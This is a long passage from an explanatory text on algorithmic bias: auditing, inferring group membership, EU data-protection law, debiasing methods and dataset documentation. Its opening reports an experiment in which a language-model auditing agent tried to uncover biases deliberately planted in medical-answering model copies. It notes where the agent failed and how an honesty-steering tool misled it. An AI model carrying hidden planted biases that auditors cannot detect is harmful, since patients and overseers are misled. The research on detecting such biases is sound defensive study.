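An auditing agent, built on another language model, then investigated 163 of the biased copies. It was told that each copy answered medical questions and might be biased, but not what the bias was. For each copy, it began with ten answers, three of them to cases with the relevant attribute. It could write its own cases, for example by changing a patient's age, and question the copy for up to 15 turns. A separate model scored how well the agent's conclusion described the planted bias, on a scale from 1 to 5.

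The agent identified the racial bias most easily and the age bias least. The biased copies' written reasoning helps explain why. When they gave a biased answer, copies with the racial bias cited the patient's race 79% of the time, those with the gender bias cited sex 44% of the time, and those with the age bias cited age only 9% of the time. The more often a copy revealed its bias, the better the agent did, with a correlation of 0.79. The agent therefore did worst when the copies gave the fewest clues, which is also when a human reader would most need its help.

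The agent also tended to stop early, using an average of 3.4 turns when it could see only the copy's answers. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings improved its results for the racial bias, but one of them worsened its results for the age bias. That tool alters a model's internal activity to encourage honest answers, and in one case it caused a copy to mention lithium, a drug the patient had never taken. The agent pursued a false theory about lithium and never tested the patient's age.

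Every copy in the main experiment had a planted bias, so the experiment didn't measure how often the agent would report bias in an unbiased model. Biases learned from ordinary training data may be less consistent than planted ones, and therefore harder to find. For now, an auditor could use such an agent to suggest hypotheses, then test each one on new cases with a sample large enough to confirm or reject it.

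## Auditing when group membership is not recorded

An auditor can't compare two groups' true positive rates without knowing who belongs to each group, and many companies don't have that information. US credit card and car loan companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race. But *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) points out that these companies generally aren't allowed to require applicants to state their race. Mortgage lenders are allowed to collect it.

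In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of *special categories* of personal data, with some exceptions. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, but age and sex are not, so a lender can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. One exception is explicit consent. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, van Bekkum (2025) argues that consent is often invalid because the organisation has much more power than the individual. Someone who needs a loan, for example, may not feel free to refuse.

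These restrictions matter because an organisation can use the same records to discriminate. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) describes a Dutch system introduced in 2013 to find errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims. The system treated nationality as a risk factor. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and made them repay large sums.

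Discrimination is harder to find when nobody records group membership. Van Bekkum gives the example of an agency looking for students who falsely claim to live away from home to get a larger grant. Its model uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. These features could be proxies for ethnicity, and the agency can't find out without knowing some students' ethnicity. In the real Dutch audit behind this example, the auditor lacked that information and tested for bias against other groups instead.

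### Four ways to fill the gap

| Method | How it works | Main source of error | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Applicants or customers state their own group | People who answer may differ from people who don't | The company could leak or misuse the answers |
| Trusted third party | A body that already holds the information matches it to the company's decisions and returns totals for each group | Some records don't match, or the categories don't suit the audit | Totals for very small groups can reveal individuals |
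| Volunteer panel | Volunteers state their group and let the auditor run the model on their data | Volunteers may not resemble real applicants | The volunteers' data could leak |
| Inference | The auditor estimates each person's group from their surname and address | Wrong guesses may be related to the outcome | The company labels people without their knowledge |

When a company asks people which group they belong to, the timing can affect the audit's results. Suppose 1,000 people in group B apply for a loan and the lender approves half of them. If it asks about ethnicity afterwards, and 80% of the approved applicants reply but only 40% of the rejected ones do, then 400 of the 600 replies come from approved applicants. The group's approval rate appears to be 67% instead of 50%. Asking before the decision avoids this, but some people will refuse because they fear the answer will count against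 them.

The lender doesn't need to ask every customer. In the earlier calculation, detecting a gap between true positive rates of 85% and 75% took about 820 members of each group if 30% of them were positive cases. If a group makes up 10% of customers, the lender would need answers from about 8,200 people to find 820 members. If only half replied, it would have to ask about 16,400.

A national statistics office could act as a trusted third party. Its published averages are less useful than matched records because, as van Bekkum notes, figures on ethnicity by postcode describe all residents, not just the students who received a grant. Matched records need protection even when the company sees only totals. If three members of a group applied and the total shows that none succeeded, anyone who knows one of the three learns that person's result.

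A volunteer panel works well for a camera or a speech recogniser, because the auditor can observe the right answer. Sony AI's collection of photographs of paid participants is one such panel. Panels work less well for lending, because they show how the model scores the volunteers but not how the lender treated past applicants.

### Inferring ethnicity from surname and address

The best-known inference method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which combines US census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. Suppose group B makes up 10% of a country but 40% of one district, and everyone else belongs to group A. A certain surname belongs to 6 in 1,000 people in B and 1 in 1,000 people in A. For someone with that surname in that district, Bayes' rule gives:

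P(B | surname, district) = (0.4 × 0.006)/(0.4 × 0.006 + 0.6 × 0.001) = 0.0024/0.0030 = 80%

In a district of 10,000 people, this means 24 people in B and 6 in A have the surname. Surname or location alone gives only a 40% probability of belonging to B. The calculation assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. It would be wrong if, for example, most members of B with this surname lived in another part of the country.

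The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, according to Kallus, Mao and Zhou's *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019). Critics objected that the method exaggerates gaps, and Chen's team set out to explain why.

### How inference inflates or hides a gap

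An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. The *threshold method* assigns each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it is above a cutoff, such as 50%, and leaves out everyone else. The *weighted method* splits each person between groups, so someone with an 80% probability of belonging to B counts as 0.8 of a person in B and 0.2 in A.

Suppose the auditor knows only which of two neighbourhoods each applicant lives in. The first has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the second has 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The first two cases in the table come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is another invented case. Each gap is group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

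| Case | Approved in first neighbourhood | Approved in second neighbourhood | True gap | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the neighbourhood matters | 70 from A, 30 from B | None | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2. B does better than its neighbours | 49 from A, 24 from B | 6 from A, 21 from B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 3. A does better than its neighbours | 42 from A, 8 from B | 24 from A, 26 from B | 32 | 0 | 0 |

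The threshold method assigns everyone in the first neighbourhood to A and everyone in the second to B. In case 1 it therefore counts 30 approved people from B as members of A, and 30 rejected people from A as members of B. Both mistakes widen the measured gap. In case 3 the lender approves 66% of A and 34% of B, but it approves half of each neighbourhood, so both methods measure a gap of zero.

The weighted method is right only if, among people with the same surname and address, approval doesn't depend on group. Chen and colleagues prove that its error is:

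error in a group's approval rate = −(average covariance between membership and approval)/(group's share of applicants)

The covariance here is the share of a neighbourhood's applicants who are both in the group and approved, minus what that share would be if membership and approval were unrelated. For A in case 3, it is 0.42 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07 in the first neighbourhood and 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09 in the second, an average of 0.08. Since A makes up half the applicants, the method understates A's approval rate by 0.08/0.5, or 16 points, and overstates B's by the same amount, which hides the whole 32-point gap. The method therefore fails when a lender treats neighbours differently because of their ethnicity, which is the kind of discrimination an auditor most wants to find.

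Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on public mortgage data, which record applicants' race. They inferred race from location alone. The threshold method generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff, while the weighted method tended to understate it.

### Reporting a range instead of one figure

Kallus and colleagues prove that, without unrealistically strong assumptions, proxies can't determine the gap exactly, however many records the auditor has. They recommend reporting every value of the gap that is consistent with the data. In case 3, the auditor knows that the lender approved 50 people in the first neighbourhood, where only 30 applicants belong to B, so between 20 and 50 of those approved belong to A. In the second neighbourhood, the number is between 0 and 30. In total, the lender approved between 20 and 80 of A's 100 applicants. The rest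 of the 100 approvals went to B, so the gap could be anything from −60 to 60 points.

Better proxies narrow the range. Suppose the first neighbourhood had 95 applicants from A and 5 from B, with 60 approvals, while the second had 5 from A and 95 from B, with 40 approvals. The gap would then be between 10 and 30 points, so the auditor could conclude, without knowing anyone's ethnicity, that A had the higher approval rate. This assumes that the applicants in each neighbourhood have the same ethnic mix as its residents. With a small sample, the auditor would also have to widen the range to allow for chance.

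Calculating the range first can help a lender decide whether to collect sensitive data. A range that excludes zero may be enough to show that a gap exists, while a range from −60 to 60 is good evidence that surnames and addresses are not enough to measure it. Inferring ethnicity also carries legal risk, since the GDPR covers data that reveal ethnic origin and the guess itself may count as sensitive data.

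### What Article 4a allows

The EU's AI Act originally let only *providers* of high-risk systems, broadly the organisations that develop them, use special categories of data to look for bias. The aim of allowing this, according to the Act's *Recital 70*, was to protect people from discrimination by biased systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with a broader one.

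Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation may process such data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must also meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
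3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Synthetic data may not remove the need for real data. Van Bekkum points out that a provider needs a representative sample of real records to create representative synthetic ones.

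The new article extends the permission to *deployers*, the organisations that use AI systems, and to systems that are not high-risk. The bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. One example in the regulation is tools that score applications for public permits and licences. Dating apps could also be covered. Van Bekkum describes a Dutch dating app that the national human rights institute told to correct its algorithm. The app did not qualify for the original exception because dating apps aren't high-risk.

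The extension creates no duty to test for bias, whereas Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for it. This difference matters because the GDPR also requires an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. Van Bekkum considers the legal duty the most plausible basis for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a gives companies using the extension no such duty, so they may have to rely on their "legitimate interest" in preventing discrimination. People can object to that use, and if many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

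### How narrow the permission should be

In January 2026, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the draft's extension in principle but asked for tighter limits. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They wanted to restore "strictly necessary" where the draft required only that the processing be "necessary". For systems that aren't high-risk, they wanted to permit the processing only when the bias could have effects serious enough to justify using such data.

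The final text restored "strictly necessary" and lists the kinds of harm that qualify, but doesn't say how serious the harm must be, so much depends on how regulators apply the necessity test. According to van Bekkum, EU case law requires the least intrusive measure that works. A lender that wanted to compare approval rates for two ethnic groups would struggle to justify permanently recording every customer's ethnicity if a sample were enough.

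The argument for measurement is that people are also harmed when nobody looks for bias. A leak from a sample of 16,400 customers would harm some of them, while a biased model could affect every member of a group who applies for a loan. The EDPB and EDPS acknowledge that undetected bias may pose a wider risk than testing for it. However, Deman reports concerns that companies could use bias correction as a pretext for collecting sensitive data, and that it is hard to tell when a bias has been corrected.

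These concerns are good reasons for small samples, fixed deletion dates and inspections, but they don't give auditors another way to find a gap that proxies can't reveal. The stronger criticism from the equality side is that a permission helps only when a company wants to know whether it has a gap. A lender outside the high-risk rules that would rather not find out can leave ethnicity unrecorded.

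### Can an outside auditor see the data?

The fourth condition is awkward because an independent auditor normally belongs to another organisation. Read literally, it would stop a lender from sending customers' ethnicity data to an audit firm or letting the firm view the data on the lender's computers.

Van Bekkum concluded that the same condition in the earlier provision rules out data-sharing platforms and prevents developers from passing sensitive data to deployers. The condition still seems to let a provider receive data, perhaps in anonymised form, from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a statistics office. Under this reading, a trusted third party might be able to supply data, but it remains unclear whether an auditor may see data that the company already holds.

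A lender could argue that an audit firm might not count as an "other party" if it handles data only on the lender's instructions, because the GDPR treats such a contractor as a *processor*, not a third party. The third condition also supports this reading, since it allows some authorised people to have access. But Article 4a doesn't define "other parties", and an auditor who may act only on the lender's instructions is less independent. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, which will cover bias detection.

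A cautious auditor can write the analysis program and have the lender run it, so that the auditor receives only the totals for each group, with very small groups merged or left out. To check that the lender used the complete file, the auditor can compare the number of approvals with the lender's accounts. The auditor can also add invented records with a known gap between groups to check whether the program ran correctly.

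Employers that use the same hiring tool could combine their results in a similar way. If 50 employers each have 20 applicants from one group, none can learn much alone, but their totals would cover 1,000 applicants without any employer sharing an individual's ethnicity.

The deletion rule makes repeat audits harder. After the lender deletes the ethnicity data, a second auditor can't redo the calculation, and the lender has to collect new data to find out whether the gap has returned. If the lender keeps the audit code, the totals and a description of how it drew the sample, the second auditor can at least check the method and apply it to the new data.

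## Correcting the data or the model

The lender's file shows that 60% of group A and 30% of group B repaid. The difference may be real, or clerks may have logged many of B's repaid loans as defaults. The file is consistent with both explanations, but they call for opposite responses. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) argues that datasets in general can fit opposing accounts of how they were produced equally well, and that every method for reducing bias therefore relies on causal assumptions.

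A developer therefore needs to know what is wrong with the data before correcting them. Where possible, the correction should repair that fault directly.

| Fault | Direct correction | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient: the label stands for the wrong thing | Choose a new target | The records contain a better measure for every group |
| Deficient: the label is wrong more often for one group | Relabel | The people relabelling don't make the same errors |
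| Insufficient | Collect records or features for the groups that lack them | The new data are accurate and describe people like those the model will serve |
| Outdated: the outcome has become more or less common | Recalibrate the scores | The model still ranks people correctly within each group |
| Outdated: the features now mean something different | Retrain on recent records | Each group has enough recent records |

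Changing the target from cost to illness worked well for the US health algorithm because hospitals already had records of chronic conditions. Relabelling is slower, and rechecking only suspicious records can introduce a new bias. If the lender rechecks only group B's defaults, it will correct B's false defaults but leave A's in place. New records need to be labelled just as carefully, since Ceccon and colleagues found that false labels usually did more harm than a shortage of data.

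Recalibration often has to be done separately for each group. In the lender's outdated records, the model predicted default rates of 20% for A and 40% for B, while the actual rates were 20% and 25%. If A makes up 70% of applicants, the model predicts 26% overall, and the true figure is 21.5%. Scaling down every prediction by the same proportion corrects the total, but it lowers A's predicted rate to 16.5%, which is too low, and B's to 33%, which is still too high.

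### Reweighing the lender's file

Often a developer can't get better labels or more records and has to work with the file as it stands. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed *reweighing*, which makes some records count for more than others during training. A record's weight is the frequency its combination of group and outcome would have if the two were independent, divided by the frequency it actually has:

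weight = (group's share of the file × outcome's share of the file)/(share of the file with both)

In the lender's file, 30% of applicants belong to B, 51% of all applicants repaid, and 9% belong to B and repaid. A repaid loan in B therefore gets a weight of 0.30 × 0.51/0.09, or 1.7.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 420 | 0.85 | 357 |
| A, unpaid | 280 | 1.225 | 343 |
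| B, repaid | 90 | 1.7 | 153 |
| B, unpaid | 210 | 0.7 | 147 |

The weighted repayment rate is 51% in both groups. The size of each group and the overall repayment rate stay the same, and no label changes. A model trained on the weighted file is less likely to use a postcode merely because it indicates someone's group. Weighting tends to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but it doesn't guarantee equal selection rates and isn't designed to make true positive rates equal.

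If the difference in repayment is real, the weights make the training data wrong. Repaid loans in B now count 2.4 times as much as unpaid ones, so a model that can distinguish the groups will multiply its estimated odds of repayment by 2.4 in B and by 0.69 in A. An applicant in B with a true 40% chance of repaying will score 0.62, while one in A with a true 65% chance will score 0.56. With a threshold of 0.6, the lender will approve the riskier applicant and reject the safer one. If clerks' errors caused the whole gap, equal rates would be closer to the truth, although the weights would leave every false default in the file.

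Kamiran and Calders also describe *massaging*, a more intrusive method that changes labels. In the lender's file, it would mark 63 borderline unpaid loans in B as repaid and 63 borderline repaid loans in A as unpaid. Both groups would again have a rate of 51%. If the original labels were right, this would introduce 126 errors into the training data.

A perfect model would have to make the same number of errors to equalise selection rates. Before any correction, it would approve 420 people in A and 90 in B. To equalise the rates without changing the number of loans, it would have to reject 63 repayers in A and approve 63 defaulters in B, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 87.4%. Kamiran and Calders prove that a perfect model cannot meet both conditions with fewer errors. An imperfect model can lose less accuracy, because a developer can change its least certain decisions.

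### Resampling and synthetic records

If a training algorithm can't use weights, a developer can instead *resample* the file, duplicating some records and dropping others until the numbers match the last column of the table. Kamiran and Calders chose these records at random in one version and, in another, chose those near the boundary between positive and negative predictions, where they expected past discrimination to have had the most effect.

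They tested the second version on US census data, using a decision tree to predict high incomes. The gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Deleting the column for sex left the gap at 16.7 points. They measured accuracy against the original labels. If those labels were biased, some of the apparent errors would be correct decisions, so a small drop in measured accuracy doesn't always mean worse decisions.

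Duplicates add no information about a group. *Synthetic records* are new rows that a program generates from existing ones. A common method, SMOTE, takes two similar records with the same label and creates another between them. For example, it might use two repaid loans, to customers earning £20,000 and £24,000, to create a third repaid loan to a customer earning £22,000. This is reasonable if people who fall between two similar records behave like the people in those records, but it provides no evidence about people unlike anyone in the file.

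Synthetic records also copy faults in the originals. Suppose doctors have diagnosed only half of the sick people in one group. A generator trained on the group's records will produce a synthetic population in which half of the sick people have no diagnosis. The group will look better represented, but the model will learn the same underdiagnosis from more examples.

The method is safer when a developer knows which changes don't affect the label. Mirroring a photograph of a mole doesn't change the diagnosis, so a developer can use *data augmentation*, which means adding altered copies, to make a model less sensitive to such differences. It can't replace photographs of dark skin, because darkening a picture of light skin doesn't show how a melanoma would look on dark skin. Test sets should contain only real records, since a synthetic test set could share the training data's faults.

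### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises a model's average error, which can be low even if the model performs poorly on a small group. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the error of the group with the highest error, by giving groups with large errors more weight during training.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared group DRO with simpler methods on two image and two text datasets. Each group was a combination of a label and another attribute. In one dataset, the task was to decide whether a celebrity was blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. A model could do well on average by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair.

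*Subsampling* cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Here it kept 5,548 photographs and discarded 97% of the data, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 79.7% to 85.6%. The table gives averages over all four datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 39 |
| Reweighting groups to count equally | 78.4% | 33 |
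| Subsampling groups to equal size | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from one dataset, in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another. Group DRO scored 78.0% on that dataset, and subsampling scored 68.9%. On the other three datasets, subsampling was ahead by about one percentage point on average. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for one type of classifier, balancing can reduce the worst group's error when extreme values are fairly common.

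All the methods needed group labels in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose between versions of each model. When they chose by average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampling and 14.9 for group DRO. A developer who can't record everyone's group may therefore get most of the benefit by recording it only for a smaller validation set.

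### Removing the records that do harm

Subsampling discards records at random, including useful ones. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, looked for the particular records that make a model fail a group. They used *data attribution*, which estimates how much each training record raises or lowers a model's confidence in the right answer to each validation case. They averaged these effects within each group and combined them into one score per record:

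score = sum over groups of (group's weight × record's average effect on the group)

The method gives larger weights to groups with larger errors. Suppose older women have a weight of 0.73 and younger women 0.27, and a photograph's average effect is −0.02 on older women and +0.03 on younger women. The photograph's score is the weighted sum, −0.0146 + 0.0081 = −0.0065. Because the score is below zero, the method removes the photograph. The developer then retrains the model on the remaining records.

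The researchers tested this on celebrity photographs labelled "young" or "old", sampled so that young women and old men outnumbered young men and old women by four to one. Removing about 10,000 photographs raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%, whereas balancing the groups would have meant removing 30,000. Many of the photographs with the lowest scores were mislabelled, such as those where platinum blond hair was recorded as grey, so the scores also give an auditor a list of records to check by hand.

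Reweighting the groups also reached 75.6%, but it required group labels for all the training data, while Jain and colleagues needed them only for validation. The drawback of their method is the amount of computing, since they trained 100 models to estimate the effects. The method also relies on correct validation labels. If doctors have underdiagnosed a group in the validation set too, the method could flag the records of correctly diagnosed patients as harmful.

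### Adjusting thresholds after training

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and change how the lender uses its scores. In the lender's file, the model approves 350 of A's 420 repayers and 60 of B's 90. Suppose half of the 30 applicants in B who scored just below the threshold repaid. If the lender lowers B's threshold to approve all 30, it approves 75 of B's repayers, and the true positive rate is 83% in both groups. The false positive rate in B rises from 10% to 17%, close to A's 18%, but precision in B falls from 75% to 68%.

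Setting a separate decision threshold for each group is a simple correction that is hard to beat on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data, using both ordinary methods and methods designed for fairness. They then applied this correction to the most accurate model for each task. At every level of inequality in error rates, the corrected model was at least as accurate as every other model.

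Earlier studies had often found otherwise, partly because a new fairness method can look good just by starting from a better model. To check for this, Cruz and Hardt reset each "fair" model's thresholds to maximise its accuracy, ignoring fairness, which showed how good its underlying scores were. They also let threshold adjustment leave as much inequality as its competitors did, whereas earlier comparisons had usually required it to remove the gap completely. They didn't test images or text, and they take no position on whether developers should equalise error rates.

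The main objection to separate thresholds is legal, since two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants on grounds such as race and sex, so a lender that used separate thresholds would clearly risk violating it. Even a real difference between groups may not justify separate treatment. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that barred insurers from charging women less than men from December 2012, despite evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

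They recommend using the protected attribute only during training, so that the finished model doesn't need it. On the census data, their methods worked about as well without it as with it. This approach avoids an explicit rule for each group, though a lender might still have to defend weights it chose by group. A lender could also lower the threshold for everyone, which helps repayers in both groups but means accepting more defaults.

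### How much the newer methods add

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested 13 methods on up to seven image datasets. They tuned each method separately, using more than 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Most of the methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Group DRO made results worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets, and resampling improved results for both groups on only two.

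These results are less favourable to balancing than those of Idrissi and colleagues, and the choice of datasets may explain part of the difference. One dataset in both studies consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Many methods did well on it. Tan and colleagues suspect that artificial associations, such as the one between bird and background, are easier to remove than the differences between real social groups.

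Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, did best. It raised overall performance on all seven datasets without noticeably lowering it for the worst-served group on any of them. The paper presents this as a gain in fairness as well, but the performance gap between groups widened slightly on five of the datasets. Both groups generally gained, but the better-served group often gained more.

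Using a larger model didn't reliably help. The accuracy gap in LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about images, grew from 3.9 to 7.3 percentage points between its smallest and largest versions, while average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.8%.

Specialised methods may still be worthwhile for small medical datasets. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which combines several models, reports better results than every method it was compared with on two collections of skin images that Tan and colleagues also used. Gains have been modest in other medical work. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested corrections in the software that reconstructs medical images before another model analyses them. The better one reduced bias between the sexes by a median of 16.5%.

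### Equality by making people worse off

The lender could also have closed its equal opportunity gap by raising A's threshold until it approved only 280 of the 420 repayers. The true positive rate would then be 67% in both groups. This would be *levelling down*, because 70 people in A who would have repaid would lose their loans and nobody in B would gain one.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why standard methods tend to equalize rates partly by making one group worse off. A developer usually asks for equal rates with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these. The method therefore approves borderline people in one group and rejects borderline people in the other, until the two rates meet between their starting values.

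They object most strongly in medicine. If a cancer screening model misses more cases in black patients than in white ones, a developer can reduce the gap by flagging more black patients for follow-up. But when flagging more would cause too many false alarms, the only way to close the remaining gap is to miss more cancers in white patients, which helps no black patient. Similarly, one method in Tan and colleagues' results nearly equalised error rates between younger and older patients in skin cancer detection, but the AUC for the worse-served group fell from 0.85 to 0.80.

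How often this happens seems to depend on the type of data. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of image models in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate for every group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to 32 prediction tasks on tabular data and found that one group usually gained while the other lost. With reweighing, the average true positive rate rose from 60.5% to 66.1% in disadvantaged groups and fell from 70.4% to 64.6% in advantaged ones.

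Whether the advantaged group's loss is avoidable depends on what is scarce. If the lender has money for only 480 loans, approving more people in B means approving fewer in A. A diagnosis isn't scarce in that way, although follow-up scans may be. Chen and colleagues applied the best recent method only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. However, the developer must know each person's group at the time of the decision, which raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

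Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *levelling up*, in which the developer sets a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. The lender might require a true positive rate of at least 80%. It would then have to approve 12 more of B's repayers, but would not need to reject any more applicants in A. However, some of the extra people it approves will default.

A rule that no group may lose anything also has a weakness, because a group's existing results may be better than they should be. If assessors overrated male candidates, a corrected model should recommend fewer of them. The rule is easier to defend when the labels are reliable. In either case, developers should publish each group's rates before and after the correction, because the gap between groups doesn't show whether it was narrowed by levelling down.

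### Gains that disappear at another hospital

A correction that works on the developer's test data can fail elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and several methods for reducing bias. The corrections often worked on other patients from the same source. An ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and another method closed the gap with little loss of overall performance.

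The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute, they checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere. For age and fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. But in five combinations it was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but weak. Overall accuracy, by contrast, carried over well.

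One possible reason is that a correction is fitted to the relationship between a group and a disease at a particular hospital. If older patients at one hospital have more heart disease than those at another, an adjustment that equalises errors at the first may be too large at the second. Fairer models also had larger gaps in calibration between groups when predicting that an X-ray showed no disease, so a hospital that relied on the models' probabilities could be worse off after the correction, even in Boston.

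Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal data revealed less about patients' age, race or sex were often the fairest at new hospitals. A developer could use this finding to choose between models when no outside data are available. The pattern is not guaranteed to hold, so each hospital should still test the model on its own patients before using it.

### When to withdraw the data or not build the model

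Sometimes no correction is good enough. Reweighing the file of job candidates could make a model recommend equal shares of men and women, but within each sex it would still recommend the people whom assessors tended to like. The employer would have no better evidence of who could do the job. If the employer can't measure how people perform at work, or has records only for people whom the same assessors chose, it may have no suitable target for a model to predict.

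A dataset is worth repairing if someone can locate the faults. LAION could release a cleaned version of its image collection because it had lists of links to remove. A lender that knows only that around a third of B's defaults are false has no such list. If it can't recheck the loans, it should stop using the file to predict repayment, though it could still use it for other purposes, such as counting applications. It should also review any models it has trained on the file.

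A minimum rate can help a developer decide whether to release a corrected model. For example, a hospital might require a screening model to find at least 80% of cases in every group when tested on the hospital's own recent patients. It should set this minimum before work on the correction starts, since a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to accept 76%.

If the lender abandons the model, people will make the decisions instead, and they may do worse. For example, if loan officers approve 60% of B's repayers and the flawed model approves 67%, abandoning the model leaves B's repayers worse off. The lender should compare the officers and the model on the same applications before deciding. It could also use the model only to approve people and send everyone else to a loan officer, which would help repayers the model missed if the officers can recognise them.

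## Records, internal review and repeat audits

A hospital that requires a screening model to find 80% of cases in every group needs a dated record of that figure. Without one, a team whose model reached only 76% could claim that the minimum had always been 75%. Auditors also need a record of how the data were collected and labelled. A table of loans doesn't show which applicants the lender left out, what its clerks counted as a default or when that definition changed. The lender has to record these details while the people who know them still work there.

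### Datasheets and model cards

In the electronics industry, a component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Timnit Gebru and colleagues adapted the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Their *datasheet* is a set of questions about why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who maintains it. One question is about tasks the dataset should not be used for. In a sample answer about a collection of face photographs, Gebru and colleagues rule out high-stakes tasks.

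A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, documents a trained model. The template, reproduced in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), covers intended and out-of-scope uses, relevant groups, performance measures, decision thresholds, and the data used for training and testing. Developers who can't fully describe their training data should at least report how the data are distributed across those groups.

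For the lender's invented file and model, an extract from the two documents might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict whether applicants for personal loans will repay |
| Intended population | Adults applying for personal loans in the lender's four regions |
| Contents | 1,000 loans, 700 to group A and 300 to group B |
| Source dates | Applications from 2021 and 2022, repayments up to December 2025 |
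| Label | "Repaid" means no instalment more than 90 days late; clerks entered this by hand |
| Group membership | Stated by applicants, not inferred |
| Known gaps | No rejected applicants; only 20 people aged 60 and over in the west |
| Doubts about labels | Clerks may have logged some of B's repaid loans as defaults; nobody has rechecked them |
| Unsuitable uses | Predicting repayment by people the lender would have rejected |
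| Test result | True positive rate 83% in A and 67% in B; gap of 17 points (95% interval 6 to 27) |
| Retest | By June 2027, or sooner if the lender changes the model, threshold or label |
| Contact | Head of credit data |

The entries about gaps and unsuitable uses are the most likely to prevent a mistake. A colleague who wanted to use the file to set a policy for people the lender currently rejects would learn that the file holds no evidence about those people. *Data Cards* (2022), which offers a similar template, recommends listing the unsuitable uses the developer knows of, because nobody can list them all. The lender could also add the three figures of the Data Bias Profile, but they wouldn't show that clerks had entered the labels by hand.

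### How completely developers fill them in

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four public websites for 39 items of information. For 95% of the datasets, the download page described tasks people had already used the data for. Only 39% of the pages explained how the creators had sampled, cleaned or labelled the data, 19% gave the dates of collection, and 2% named uses to avoid. None explained what happened to older versions. Some of this information may appear in research papers, which the study did not examine, but many users will see only the download page.

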